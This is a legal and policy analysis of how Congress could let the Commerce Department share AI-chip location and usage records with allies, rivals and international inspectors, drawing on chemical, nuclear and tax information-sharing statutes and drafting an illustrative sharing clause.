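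If a company refuses a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant. For a challenge inspection, which another treaty member can demand when it suspects cheating, the government needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. Samples that inspectors collect in the United States can't go to a foreign laboratory.

**Harm to industry.** Every January the president must certify that the convention's limits on the most dangerous chemicals aren't significantly harming legitimate American companies. In December 2024, more than 27 years after the vote, BIS (2024) was still collecting comments from companies for the next certification.

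The rule on samples shows how a reasonable protection can weaken a treaty. If every member adopted it, the OPCW would have to use laboratories inside the country it was inspecting to test for cheating. A Senate worried about chip secrets might similarly insist that chips with signs of tampering stay in American laboratories, and a rival would then ask for the same right.

The first mandate statute also needn't anticipate every objection to a future treaty, because the Senate can use conditions like these to add protections when it sees the actual terms. The Senate won't have that chance if the president uses an executive agreement, so Congress would have to include in the statute any protections it considers essential.

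The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect for the United States on April 29, 1997, but Congress didn't pass the act implementing it until October 1998, and Commerce didn't issue its first rules until December 30, 1999. For 32 months, the treaty required industry data that the United States had no rules to collect. A chip mandate would avoid this gap because BIS would have the power to collect data before any treaty existed.

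### Nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. An Additional Protocol gives it more information and access than its older inspection agreements do. The United States signed its protocol in June 1998, and Congress passed the implementing law in December 2006. U.S. Code's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty—United States Additional Protocol Implementation* explains that the United States already had nuclear weapons and didn't have to accept these inspections. It volunteered partly to encourage other countries to do the same.

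Commerce and other agencies write the reporting rules. Companies report on activities such as uranium mining, nuclear fuel research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. A company that willfully fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation, and the individuals responsible can face up to five years in prison.

This law protects the reports much more simply than the chemical law does. One sentence in the U.S. Code exempts from FOIA anything the government acquires under the act or the protocol, so officials don't need to decide whether a particular line is confidential business information. But the sentence doesn't list recipients or set a special penalty for leaks. The government can give the reports to the IAEA because the president has general authority to carry out the protocol, which already specified what the United States would declare. A similar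 authority would have no effect without a treaty to carry out.

Congress was most careful about national security. Under the protocol, the United States can exclude any location or information of direct national security significance. The U.S. Code requires it to exclude Defense and Energy Department sites that meet that description. The Code also provides no authority to give Restricted Data or other classified information to the IAEA.

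At least 60 days before the first declaration goes to the IAEA, and again before any revision, the president must also send Congress a list of the sites he intends to declare. The accompanying report must give the reasons for declaring each site and certify that every agency with a security interest in the site has examined it.

BIS could review chip records the same way. If Operator A did secret work for the US military, the Defense Department could object before the site record left Washington. The exclusion would be harder to copy in a treaty with a rival. If Washington left out A's facility, the reported US total would fall from 10,000 chips to 1,000. The rival would demand the right to make similar exclusions and could use it to hide its own largest data centers. It might be better to count the chips at an excluded facility but withhold its address, logs and usage records.

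The nuclear law is also meant to keep inspections from causing companies ordinary regulatory trouble. The U.S. Code bars employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and of the federal workplace and mine safety agencies from taking part in IAEA visits to private sites. The chemical act also keeps environmental and workplace safety staff out of inspections, but it requires officials to give company information to other federal agencies for use in enforcing any law. Keeping regulators away from inspections gives companies more reason to cooperate. A broader promise not to use the records for enforcement would be awkward for chips, because BIS will collect the records to catch smugglers.

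### Tax information

Section 6103 of the tax code forbids officials to disclose anything about a taxpayer unless the code allows it. The exception for foreign governments, section 6103(k)(4), is one sentence long. *Disclosure to Foreign Countries Pursuant to Tax Treaties* (2023), part of the IRS staff manual, quotes it in full.

The recipient must be a "competent authority", the official an agreement designates to handle exchanges. The recipient's government must have a tax treaty with the United States, or another convention or bilateral agreement on exchanging tax information. Officials may disclose tax information "only to the extent provided in, and subject to the terms and conditions of" that agreement.

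The exception in section 6103 names no country and leaves each agreement to define what the two governments exchange, so it automatically covers new agreements of the right kind. For example, Congress enacted the exception in 1976, and the United States signed a tax treaty with China in 1984. The Senate had to approve the treaty, but Congress didn't have to add China to section 6103.

The exception also covers a kind of agreement that did not exist in 1976. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010 made foreign banks report accounts held by Americans. Under the Treasury's Model 1 agreements, banks report to their own government, which passes the data to the IRS. Some reports wrongly indicated that no US taxpayer number was available, and the IRS's lawyers had to decide whether the agency could send the correct information back. *Chief Counsel Advice 202346025* (2023) concluded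 that section 6103(k)(4) was the main legal basis for doing so through the foreign competent authority.

The Senate never voted on those agreements as treaties, and an executive agreement that rests only on the president's own powers may not satisfy the Trade Secrets Act. If Congress wrote an exception for chip data like the tax one, the legal authority for each disclosure would come from Congress, even if the president negotiated the details alone.

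Under the exception, the IRS answers requests about particular taxpayers, volunteers information it thinks a partner needs, and automatically sends some records, such as reports of tax withheld from payments to foreigners. The same wording in a chip-data statute could therefore support both a serial-number check for an ally and a monthly exchange with a treaty partner.

A senior IRS official, acting as the US competent authority, must authorize disclosures, and the IRS must record each one. It generally doesn't send complete tax returns or information that could identify a confidential informant.

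In 2000, Congress gave similar protection to information that foreign governments send by adding section 6105. With some exceptions, the section prohibits disclosing information exchanged in confidence under a bilateral or multilateral tax agreement. The IRS stamps incoming information so that staff can recognize it, and generally can't pass it to the Justice Department or other agencies for purposes unrelated to federal taxes. A rival government that sent its own chip records to the United States would want a similar rule.

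| | Chemical weapons act | Additional Protocol act | Tax exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may receive the data? | The OPCW's staff and other treaty members | The IAEA | The competent authority of a government with an exchange agreement |
| What may the recipient use it for? | Checking compliance with the convention | Checking nuclear activities under the protocol | Usually only the taxes that the agreement covers |
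| What can happen to a US official who leaks it? | Up to five years in prison | No special penalty; up to one year under the Trade Secrets Act | Up to five years in prison, and the taxpayer can sue for damages |
| What if the recipient leaks it? | Compensation from the United States, sanctions and withheld dues | Nothing specific in the act | Whatever the agreement and the recipient's own law provide |
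| Did the agreement exist before the statute? | Yes; the US signed in 1993 | Yes; the US signed in 1998 | Some agreements did, but the exception also covers later ones |

### Using these models before a chip treaty exists

The tax exception suits a chip mandate because Congress can write it without knowing who the partner will be. The exception has no effect until the United States has an agreement, and then BIS can share only the records named in that agreement. The chemical act's order that officials "shall" provide information makes sense only when a treaty already defines the information. Congress would be safer using "may" in a law passed before any agreement exists.

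Congress would give up more control over chip data than it did over tax data, though. When Congress wrote the tax exception, the United States had decades of experience with tax treaties, and legislators could see what partners usually exchanged. There is no chip agreement they could look at to see what they would be approving. If Congress copied the tax sentence word for word, a president could promise Operator A's usage records to a rival in an executive agreement, and BIS could send them without a vote in Congress.

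That justifies adding minimum terms to the sentence but is a weak reason to reject it. Section 1761(h) probably already lets the Commerce Secretary send the same records after determining that release is in the national interest. It requires no agreement and sets no conditions on the recipient. A tax-style clause that required an agreement and set minimum protections could leave companies better off if Congress also stopped officials from using the general exception to avoid it.

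According to the IRS manual, tax treaties exclude information that would reveal business or trade secrets. The same exclusion in a chip agreement would keep out usage records and leave the parties arguing about whether it covered site records. It would cause more trouble for chips than for taxes, because a tax authority can do most of its work without a company's trade secrets, while a partner checking computing power may need the numbers that companies keep secret. Negotiators would have to name the protected records they wanted to exchange and limit how the recipient could use them.

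Reporting ranges, as chemical declarations do, would only partly solve the problem. If BIS reported chips in bands of 100 to 1,000 and 1,000 to 10,000, the entry for Operator A would no longer reveal that it has 9,000, but the total for the three entries could be anywhere from 1,200 to 12,000. Broad ranges are acceptable for phosgene because the convention doesn't cap a plant's legitimate production, but they would be nearly useless for checking a limit of 10,000 chips.

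The tax sentence also wouldn't cover an international inspectorate, which isn't the competent authority of a foreign government. Congress would need to name international bodies as a separate class of recipient. The statute couldn't refer to a confidentiality annex like the OPCW's, because none would exist yet, but it could require any future body to have staff secrecy agreements, access rules and a procedure for investigating leaks.

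Congress could enact several of the protections for companies without a treaty. It could set a five-year penalty for leaks, order BIS to classify each field on its forms, require a record of every disclosure and give companies a way to seek compensation. The nuclear law's 60-day notice to Congress would work for a new agreement or a new category of data, but requiring it before a serial-number check would give smugglers time to move the chips.

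An early clause would also give companies some of the warning that counts under *Monsanto*. But if the clause allowed sharing under any future agreement, Operator A's parent wouldn't know which data might go abroad, or to whom, so the statute should also name the kinds of records an agreement could cover. Chemical companies never faced this uncertainty, because the convention had existed for years before BIS sent them a form.

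Under both the chemical and the nuclear law, the US government declares plants on its own territory, where it can escort inspectors and obtain warrants. Most covered chips will be abroad, a situation neither law deals with. In the running example, the 10,000 chips are in a third country. If that country was a treaty member, it would normally declare the chips itself, and BIS's records would be used as a check. If it wasn't a member, its government might object to the US government describing its data centers to a rival. A US statute can authorize BIS to send the records anyway, but the country could then stop letting BIS's inspectors in.

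## Draft the sharing clause

A workable sharing clause would let BIS answer an ally's smuggling inquiry after receiving a written promise, but would let it share data with a rival only after the Senate or Congress had approved an agreement. The clause would take up about two pages. The indented wording below is illustrative, and nobody appears to have proposed a clause like it in Congress. "The Secretary" means the Secretary of Commerce, and "chip data" means anything BIS collects under the mandate, divided into country totals, site records, chip logs and usage records. BIS's existing exchanges with other governments, such as notices of refused licenses, would continue under current law.

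### Lift the secrecy rules by name

> (a) Despite section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, section 301(g) of title 13 and section 1905 of title 18, the Secretary may disclose chip data to a foreign recipient under this section. Such a disclosure is authorized by law for purposes of section 1905. It does not make the data public or end its exemption from release under section 552(b)(3) of title 5.

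Each citation removes a separate doubt about whether BIS may share the data. Naming section 1761(h) settles whether a foreign ministry is part of "the public". Section 301(g) protects export filings, which BIS might use to check company reports, and section 1905 is the Trade Secrets Act. The last sentence prevents a journalist from arguing that BIS waived the FOIA exemption by sending a file abroad.

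Drafters often write "notwithstanding any other provision of law" instead of listing the laws to override. That phrase would cover any secrecy rule they had forgotten, but it would also appear to override the laws on tax returns and personal records, and the rule that bars sharing US intelligence with United Nations bodies unless the president lifts it. The committees responsible for those laws would reasonably object. A list is safer, though drafters might leave out a secrecy rule that blocks sharing.

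BIS may not strictly need the reference to the Trade Secrets Act. In a 1981 opinion on the previous export law, the Justice Department wrote that a law can authorize disclosure "in a general way" and that a national-interest determination would be enough. It also saw no legal reason why one determination could not cover a whole class of information, which would support a monthly exchange under a single determination. But the opinion addressed sharing with US law enforcement and intelligence agencies rather than foreign governments. It also quotes a Senate committee that wanted to keep export details from "foreign and domestic competitors" of American firms, and a rival government that owns a cloud company is very close to being such a competitor.

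> (b) The Secretary may not use the national-interest exception in section 1761(h) to give chip data to a foreign government or international body, except to arrange an inspection.

Without subsection (b), an official could avoid every condition in the rest of the clause by using the old exception. BIS needs the carve-out for inspections because it has to tell China's commerce ministry which company it wants to visit.

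The White House would probably resist subsection (b) because it takes a power away from the president as well as from Commerce. According to the 1981 opinion, the president can direct the Secretary to make a determination. A fallback is to apply the subsection only to Huizenga's "destinations of concern", such as countries under a US arms embargo. Officials would then keep their discretion over sharing with allies.

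### Choose the recipients

> (c) The Secretary may disclose chip data to—
>
> (1) a foreign customs, export-control or law enforcement agency that the Secretary has designated with the agreement of the Secretary of State, for a specific investigation of chip smuggling;
>
> (2) the government of a country that is party to a qualifying agreement; or
>
> (3) an international body that a qualifying agreement names.
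>
> The Secretary may not designate an agency of a destination of concern.

The sharing clause could reuse the phrase "ally or partner" from Congress's 2025 investment law, but the U.S. Code's *§4588 Exemption From Disclosure* doesn't define it. Officials like the discretion this gives them, but a company can't tell whether its data might go to Canada or to Vietnam, and a rival that signed a treaty could plausibly call itself a partner.

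The MATCH Act, the chipmaking-equipment bill in the same defense package, sorts countries differently. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) lists "countries of concern", including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and defines any other country that makes the key equipment as an "allied supplier country". That rule is clear and works for a bill about a few equipment makers, but it would be too broad for data sharing, because a country can stay off the list and still have officials who take money from smugglers.

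Designating individual agencies instead of whole governments avoids some of this. For example, BIS now requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, and Malaysian customs officers may be the ones who find a diverted shipment. Commerce could designate Malaysia's customs service without vouching for the entire government. Commerce should publish the list of designated agencies, even though countries left off it will complain.

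The harder choice is whether to mention rivals. Many supporters of the mandate want it because they distrust China, and a clause limited to allies would be easier to pass. But a treaty on AI computing power would matter most between rivals. Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest reading their study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, as an answer to how Washington and Beijing would check each other's compliance. Under subsection (c), a rival gets no data until an agreement qualifies, so the benefit of including rivals now is modest. Companies would learn early that such an exchange is possible, and Congress would set minimum terms before anyone has a deal to defend.

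The clause needs a separate line for international bodies because "government" doesn't cover them. The agreement that names a body should also state which member governments may see the files. Otherwise, a rival with a seat on the body's board could obtain files it couldn't get directly from the United States.

### Choose the legal instrument

> (d) An agreement qualifies if it names the categories of chip data that the parties will exchange, and if—
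>
> (1) the Senate has consented to its ratification or an Act of Congress has approved it; or
>
> (2) no party is a destination of concern, and the President sent the text to Congress at least 60 days before it took effect.

A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, but the Senate can attach conditions once it has seen the terms. Approval by statute gives the House a vote too and needs only a majority in each chamber, although ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes. Congress used this route for arms control in 1972, when it approved the interim agreement with the Soviet Union on missile launchers by joint resolution. There is little reason to require one route over the other, so subsection (d)(1) accepts either.

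An executive agreement is much faster and is probably enough for an exchange with Japan or the Netherlands. But in an exchange with a rival, it would let one president promise to share American companies' records without any vote.

The approval rule may also be less of a burden than it seems. The U.S. Code's *§ 2573. Policy formulation* forbids officials to use any act to commit the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" without a treaty or further legislation. Section 2573 wouldn't apply to an agreement that only exchanges data. It might apply to a cap on computing power that covered military data centers, though lawyers could argue about whether a chip is an armament. A rival would seldom want the data for its own sake, so the exchange would probably be part of a deal that includes a cap, and the president might have to go to Congress anyway.

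Congress already has a notice law for executive agreements, the Case-Zablocki Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*, the 1972 act required the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of agreements that had not gone to the Senate as treaties. Congress strengthened the act in 2022. *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* explains that the State Department must now send agreements monthly, with a detailed description of the legal authority for each. It must also send non-binding instruments that could significantly affect US foreign policy. Without that requirement, two governments could avoid the act by exchanging chip records under a "political understanding" that neither calls an agreement.

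BIS could not avoid the act by making its own arrangement with a foreign counterpart. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023) applies to every agency that negotiates international agreements.

The notice usually comes after the signing, however, and the texts go to congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees, but not to the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. A statement printed in the Congressional Record (2022) called the strengthened act "only the starting point" and no substitute for consulting Congress. The 60-day wait in subsection (d)(2) goes further, following what the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part III)* calls report-and-wait laws, which require disclosure to Congress before an agreement takes effect. The clause should define "Congress" in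 that subsection to include the Banking Committee.

A waiting period gives Congress time to object but no power to veto. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can block executive action only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Sixty days is long enough for a hearing and letters of objection, which is probably sufficient oversight for an exchange among allies.

### Match the data to the recipient

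> (e) A designated agency may receive only country totals and the records that match its investigation. Other recipients may receive only the categories that their agreement names. No one may receive usage records unless the agreement qualifies under subsection (d)(1). A country total counts as a site record if one operator holds more than half of the chips.

| Kind of data | Designated agency | Friendly government with an executive agreement | Rival with an approved agreement | International body |
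|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country totals | Yes | If named | If named | If named |
| Site records | Only sites under investigation | If named | If named | If named |
| Chip logs | Only matching entries | If named | If named | If named |
| Usage records | No | No | If named | Only if the Senate or Congress approved the agreement |

The last sentence of subsection (e) covers totals that nearly reveal one company's count, as in the running example. The one-half threshold is arbitrary, and Commerce could refine it by regulation.

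Congress could instead ban the sharing of usage records outright. Companies would welcome that, and the June draft gives Commerce no clear power to demand those records anyway. But some treaties would be impossible to check without them. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center records what its chips did and shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. Operator C's 300 chips could supply 302,400 chip-hours in six weeks. If C could account for 290,000 of them, 12,400 would remain unexplained. Under a ban, Congress would have to amend the statute before such a treaty could work, whereas subsection (e) requires one vote on the treaty itself.

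Exempting small sites by statute would also be a mistake. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers could spread a large training run over several data centers with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so a treaty may have to count relatively small facilities.

### Limit what the recipient may do

> (f) Before receiving chip data, the recipient must agree in writing to keep it confidential, to use it only for the stated purpose, and to obtain the Secretary's written consent before passing it to anyone else, including a company that the recipient owns or controls. An agreement must state whether each party may use the data to enforce its export laws. Before any disclosure to a destination of concern, the Secretary must find that the disclosure would benefit the United States even if the recipient broke these promises.

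State-owned companies get a mention because a ministry might not think of its own cloud provider as an outsider.

The sentence on export enforcement requires negotiators to decide whether BIS can use a rival's declarations for enforcement, which they might prefer to leave vague. BIS would want to act on a declaration that revealed a smuggling ring. But a rival that expected prosecutions wouldn't declare its smuggled chips, so the count would be wrong from the start. An amnesty for declared chips might produce a better count, but it would let some smugglers off. The choice depends on the treaty, so the statute should only require negotiators to make it explicitly.

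The finding in the last sentence is deliberately strict because American courts can't enforce a rival's promise and US officials may never learn that the rival broke it. Country totals would pass easily. Site records might pass if the rival had already found most of the buildings by satellite. Usage records usually wouldn't pass unless the rival's own records were worth at least as much. Negotiators may object that this test ignores the value of promises, which is a fair objection when the other government is an ally but much less so when it is a rival.

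### Warn companies when BIS collects the data

> (g) Each form or system that BIS uses to collect chip data must state which categories BIS may share, with which class of recipient and for what purpose. The submitter must give that notice to the operator that the data describes. BIS may share data collected before the notice only with the operator's consent or under subsection (c)(1).

A company that knows the terms when it reports has a much weaker claim for compensation, as *Monsanto* showed. The second sentence matters because the submitter is often not the company whose data is being reported. If Operator B's software vendor sends B's chip logs to BIS, a notice on the vendor's screen doesn't warn B.

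The notice costs very little, so it fits the U.S. Code's instruction that BIS design its export reporting requirements to keep costs down. Some companies would want more, such as a chance to object before each transfer. Publishing each qualifying agreement some months before the first transfer would be a better protection, because it lets a company complain to Congress about the whole arrangement. Allowing objections to each transfer would produce a dispute every month in a monthly exchange, and might warn the smuggler in a smuggling case.

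### Keep routine records unclassified

> (h) Chip data remains unclassified in the form the submitter provided, and BIS may not mark it as closed to all foreign governments, unless the Under Secretary for Industry and Security finds in writing that disclosure would damage national security. BIS must keep intelligence, and comparisons that reveal weak location checks, in a separate system.

Naming one senior official makes overclassification harder. An analyst who wants to restrict Operator C's address has to give the Under Secretary, who heads the bureau, a convincing reason. The Under Secretary would need written classification authority if the post doesn't already have it.

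The president's lawyers might object that Congress can't dictate what is secret. The Supreme Court wrote in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the president's authority over national security information comes primarily from the Constitution. A serious conflict is unlikely because subsection (h) only sets a default, which a presidential appointee can lift. Adding a sentence that preserves the president's authority would reduce the risk further. BIS could adopt the same rule more quickly in a classification guide, without a statute, but a later Under Secretary could reverse it without telling anyone.

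### Protect what other governments send

> (i) Data that a foreign government or international body supplies under a qualifying agreement is exempt from release under section 552(b)(3) of title 5, whichever agency holds it. No official may disclose it except as the agreement allows. A congressional committee that receives it may not disclose it further.

Existing law protects such data less well than it seems to, and a rival's lawyers would quickly find the gaps. Section 1761(h) mentions information obtained in connection with a treaty, but its protection covers only information obtained under ECRA. A rival's declarations might go to the State Department under the treaty, where someone could request them under FOIA. Even inside Commerce, the national-interest exception would let the Secretary publish the rival's records. A separate part of section 1761(h) requires certain officials to share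 anything relevant to export enforcement with the other enforcement agencies.

Section 1761(h) lets congressional committees obtain export data and vote to disclose it. A rival won't like having its secrets subject to a vote in Congress. Ending the committees' access would offend members whose support the clause needs, so subsection (i) keeps the access and removes only the power to disclose.

### Penalties, audits, suspension and review

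> (j) An official who knowingly discloses chip data in violation of this section is subject to a fine, up to five years in prison, or both. BIS must log every foreign disclosure, and the inspector general of the Department of Commerce must audit the log each year and report to Congress.
>
> (k) The Secretary must stop disclosures to a designated agency within 30 days of finding that it has materially broken its promises. For a qualifying agreement, the President decides whether to suspend and must report the decision to Congress. Subsection (c)(1) expires after seven years. Confidentiality duties continue after any suspension or expiry.

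Five years matches the penalty in the chemical weapons act, but the penalty also depends on where the clause goes in the bill. Under Huizenga's draft, violating any provision of the chip security section counts as violating ECRA, which carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for willful offenses. If drafters put the sharing clause in that section without an exception, prosecutors could argue that an official who leaked a site record faces the same maximum as a smuggler.

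Putting the clause in its own section would avoid that problem, but companies might then be able to challenge disclosures in court, because ECRA's exemption from judicial review might not cover them. Congress should deliberately decide whether to allow such challenges. A sensible compromise would bar suits to stop a transfer but expressly preserve claims for compensation.

The US can't jail a foreign official who leaks the data, so its main sanction on recipients is to suspend sharing. Similarly, under the MATCH Act, if an ally that earned relief from US controls later weakens its own, officials must reimpose the US controls within 60 days of finding this. Automatic suspension works for a customs service, because BIS can stop answering its inquiries. It is too rigid for a treaty with a rival, because the rival would probably respond by withholding its own data, and one careless leak could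 then end verification of the whole agreement.

The MATCH Act would expire after five years, with a savings clause for obligations that arose earlier. Subsection (k) borrows this approach but applies it only to the power to help designated agencies, because an exchange under a treaty should last as long as the treaty does.

### Two gaps that a sharing clause can't fill

The record of covered chips is optional in Huizenga's draft, so even a perfect sharing clause might leave BIS with very little to share.

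In a November 2026 post about the bill's slow deadlines, Rehman argued that the record should be mandatory because it "could prove super useful for treaty verification later", as well as for enforcement now. This is the right amendment, although her suggestion is two sentences at the end of the post and doesn't deal with confidentiality, and she says she has no legal background.

Scher and Thiergart's account of how verification would work supports her. Inspectors would first establish where the chips are at a starting date, then use cameras or signals from the chips to check that they stay there. Each month without a record adds more chips whose initial locations inspectors under a later treaty would have to reconstruct from sales files.

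Congress could fix the gap by changing a few words in the enforcement paragraph:

> The Secretary shall maintain a record of covered chips outside the United States, including the operator, address and chip count of each site, and shall update it at least every three months.

This makes site records compulsory and leaves chip logs to Commerce's discretion, which keeps the cost down. Companies that use attestations should have to state the number of chips at each site. Otherwise, Operator A might give only a signed assurance that all is well, without reporting its 9,000 chips. Congress should also add "operation" to the activities that let Commerce demand information, because the current list doesn't clearly cover a foreign cloud company. BIS would need more staff than the budget estimate assumed.

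The other gap concerns chips inside the United States. Under the June draft's rules of construction, nothing in the section directs the Secretary to apply its requirements to these chips. The power to demand information also covers only exported chips, although the sentence that allows the record isn't expressly limited to them.

A rival would notice this first, because the United States hosts more AI computing power than any other country and its chips are the ones a rival would most want to count. In the running example, Washington could send the rival records of 10,000 chips in a third country but none for a data center in Virginia, so it would be asking the rival to disclose its own secrets while sharing only other people's.

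The exemption causes a smaller problem for allies. A smuggler may buy servers for an address in Texas and secretly ship them abroad. When allied customs officers send BIS the serial numbers, BIS may find no match in the record because nobody reported the export.

Congress could require domestic reporting in the mandate itself, but a national register of American data centers would provoke far more opposition than checks on exports. It could also leave the matter to the law that approves a treaty. That is legally sound but slow, as the chemical treaty showed. A middle course is a power that stays dormant until a treaty calls for it:

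> (l) The Secretary may collect the same categories of data about covered chips in the United States if an agreement that qualifies under subsection (d)(1) requires it.

Commerce could then draft its forms while the treaty was still being negotiated. Opponents will argue, with some justification, that subsection (l) lays the groundwork for a register. If the subsection endangers passage of the rest of the clause, Congress should drop it and put the power in the law approving the treaty.

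### A full clause, one sentence or silence

The shortest useful alternative is a single sentence:

> Despite section 1761(h) and section 1905 of title 18, the Secretary may disclose information obtained under this section to a foreign government or international body as provided in an international agreement in force for the United States.

| | Full clause | One sentence | Silence, with a later amendment |
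|---|---|---|---|
| An ally asks about serial numbers | BIS answers after a written promise | BIS needs an agreement with that ally, or a national-interest determination | BIS needs a national-interest determination |
| A rival wants a monthly exchange | The Senate or Congress must approve the agreement | An executive agreement may be enough | Legally possible with a determination, but exposed to challenge |
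| What companies know in advance | Which data, which recipients, which uses | That sharing is possible | That secrecy has an exception |
| Main weakness | Long, and each part invites a fight | Leaves the protections to the president | Uncertain law, and old data becomes harder to share |

The single-sentence version is easy to pass and would outlast any particular treaty. However, "agreement" includes agreements the president makes alone. Adding "approved by the Senate or by Act of Congress" would stop the president from agreeing alone to share data with rivals, but it would also require a vote for a routine exchange with Canada. The full clause is longer mostly because it treats those two cases differently.

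Silence is more defensible than it looks, because Commerce's lawyers can cite the 1981 opinion when they use the national-interest exception. But the 2025 investment law, which the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* identifies as the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, slightly weakens their position. It has both a provision for disclosures to allies and partners and a general exception for disclosures in the national security interest. If a general exception already covered foreign governments, the provision for allies would be largely unnecessary. A company could therefore argue that the exception in section 1761(h) doesn't cover them either. The argument is modest, since Congress often includes redundant provisions.

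A two-page clause that no committee has examined probably won't get into this year's defense package, which Faisal reported is due within days. Adding even the single sentence would mean reopening a text that took months to settle.

But the mandate need not take effect until about December 2027, and Congress normally passes its next defense bill around the same time. If that bill included a full clause, BIS would not yet have collected much data, and companies would submit most records under the new terms. Supporters can therefore go about a year without a clause and lose little. After that, each month without one would add data that companies supplied without knowing that a foreign government might read it.

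### Objections to authorizing sharing early

Opponents can say that every additional recipient helps smugglers and rivals. A corrupt customs officer could sell the list of sites that BIS is watching, and a rival could learn where American companies are building. The clause limits the first danger by giving an agency only the entries that match its own case, and by keeping the comparison of weak location checks in another system. It can't remove the second, because a rival that receives site records under a Senate-approved treaty will learn from them. Such a treaty is worthwhile only if the United States learns more in return. Still, present law has fewer safeguards, because a Secretary can probably release the same records today with no conditions.

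Industry may also cooperate less, for instance by lobbying for yearly attestations instead of pings. According to Representative Bill Foster's account in Newsroom America, Nvidia privately assured him that tracking was feasible but never put that in writing, and such informal help is easy to lose. But subsection (b) gives companies a new limit on the Secretary's power to send their data abroad, and a mandatory site count would leave them less room to report vaguely. Some companies would still stop supplying voluntary usage records as soon as a statute mentioned sharing them with rivals, and BIS would have to accept that loss or promise in writing not to share them.

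The political objection is the strongest for now. The chip measures aim to keep American technology away from China, and a clause that mentions giving data to rivals would give opponents of the measures an easy argument. Supporters of sharing should let the mandate pass without the clause and propose it again in 2027. If they can then keep only part of it, they should keep subsection (c)(1), because chips are being smuggled now and no treaty on computing power exists.

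Finally, a diplomat might object that the clause restricts negotiators, and that a rival could treat the list of categories as an opening offer and demand everything on it. The word "may" in subsection (a) partly addresses this, since the United States would owe no data until it signed an agreement. The clause also would not bind a later Congress, which could amend it by statute, and a Senate-approved treaty that takes effect as domestic law prevails over an earlier statute where the two conflict. The clause would bind a president who wanted to promise a rival chip data without asking either chamber.

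## Apply the clause to three requests

An ally can find out whether 300 chips are still where they should be with or without the two-page sharing clause (the "model clause"), but the clause makes the process faster. A rival's request for yearly totals is harder to handle than it seems, because the total for the example country nearly reveals Operator A's chip count. An international inspectorate that asks for usage records after an alarm should usually get a finding based on the records rather than the records themselves.

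Congress had not enacted a mandate as of December 4, 2026, so the comparison uses Huizenga's June draft, first alone and then with the model clause added. It assumes that BIS has collected the data and that the example country is outside the EU.

| Request | Answer under the June draft | Answer under the model clause | Least data that would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally: are 300 listed chips still at their site? | Yes, after a national-interest determination | Yes, after a written promise | "All confirmed", with date and method, or the serial numbers that failed |
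| Rival: yearly country totals | Yes, with a determination each year | The exact total only if the agreement names site records | One yes or no a year against the treaty's limit |
| International body: chip logs and usage records from one site | Logs after a determination; usage records only with the operator's consent | Both, if the Senate or Congress approved an agreement naming them | A neutral party's finding about the days around the alarm |

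### An ally asks about 300 chips

Customs officers in an allied country search a freight company's office and find a packing list with 300 chip serial numbers. They send it to the BIS officer at the US embassy and ask whether the chips are still at their licensed site. The serial numbers match Operator C's entire stock.

Under the June draft, BIS enforcement staff match the list against the chip log, Commerce's lawyers draft a national-interest determination, and the Secretary signs it. The matching takes minutes, but the signature could take weeks, which is long enough to move 300 chips. The Secretary could avoid the delay by signing a standing determination for serial-number checks before any request arrives. Under the model clause, an enforcement official needs only the customs service's written promise if Commerce has already designated the service with the State Department's agreement.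 Allies should therefore seek designation before they have a case.

BIS may not know the answer, which is the harder problem. If C's yearly audit was in March and the list turned up in November, BIS knows only where the chips were eight months earlier.

BIS could reply with a yes-or-no certificate, which gives the result of a check without the record behind it. To avoid misleading the recipient, the certificate needs a date, a method and a third possible result, "cannot tell". Location software would often produce that third result. Avellar and Grunewald note that timing checks offer little visibility while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, so a chip that doesn't reply might be in a crate, broken or in China. Even when a chip does reply, the reply can't show that it is in the licensed building. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts a chip's private key, the secret number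 it uses to sign its replies, could fake its location.

Smugglers can fool auditors too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the scheme filled a facility with non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, after the real servers had gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check credentials against a list submitted in advance and test that the machines run.

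The June draft would let BIS verify a chip's location in whatever way the Secretary finds appropriate, so BIS could order a fresh check before answering. One quick option is to tell C to send back a few randomly chosen chips at short notice. If 40 of the 300 chips were missing, a demand for 10 would include at least one of them about 77 percent of the time. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective. According to Tavenner, however, CSET's researchers found that mail-in inspections, which sound much the same, fell short on security. Even so, a customs service deciding whether to open a container would find an imperfect check this week more useful than a perfect one next spring.

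If all 300 chips pass, BIS can answer in one sentence. If 40 fail, the ally needs those 40 serial numbers, which reveal very little because they are already on its list. The ally does not need C's address or audit reports. BIS should still ask where each list came from, because an agency that submitted 20,000 guessed serial numbers could rebuild much of the chip log from the replies.

### A rival asks for yearly totals

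The rival's treaty office writes to the State Department, which passes the letter to Commerce. BIS first has to decide which number it is discussing. The companies' reports add up to 10,000. BIS should leave out secret estimates of smuggling, tips from allies and corrections based on export filings, because each would need a separate approval.

Operator B can use the total of 10,000 to estimate A's holdings more closely than an outsider can. If B subtracts its own 700 chips and assumes that A has the remaining 9,300, it overstates A's 9,000 by only 3.3 percent, compared with 11 percent for an outsider who assumes that A has all 10,000. The rival government might be able to make the same estimate by owning a stake in B or reading B's accounts, or it might publish the total where B can see it.

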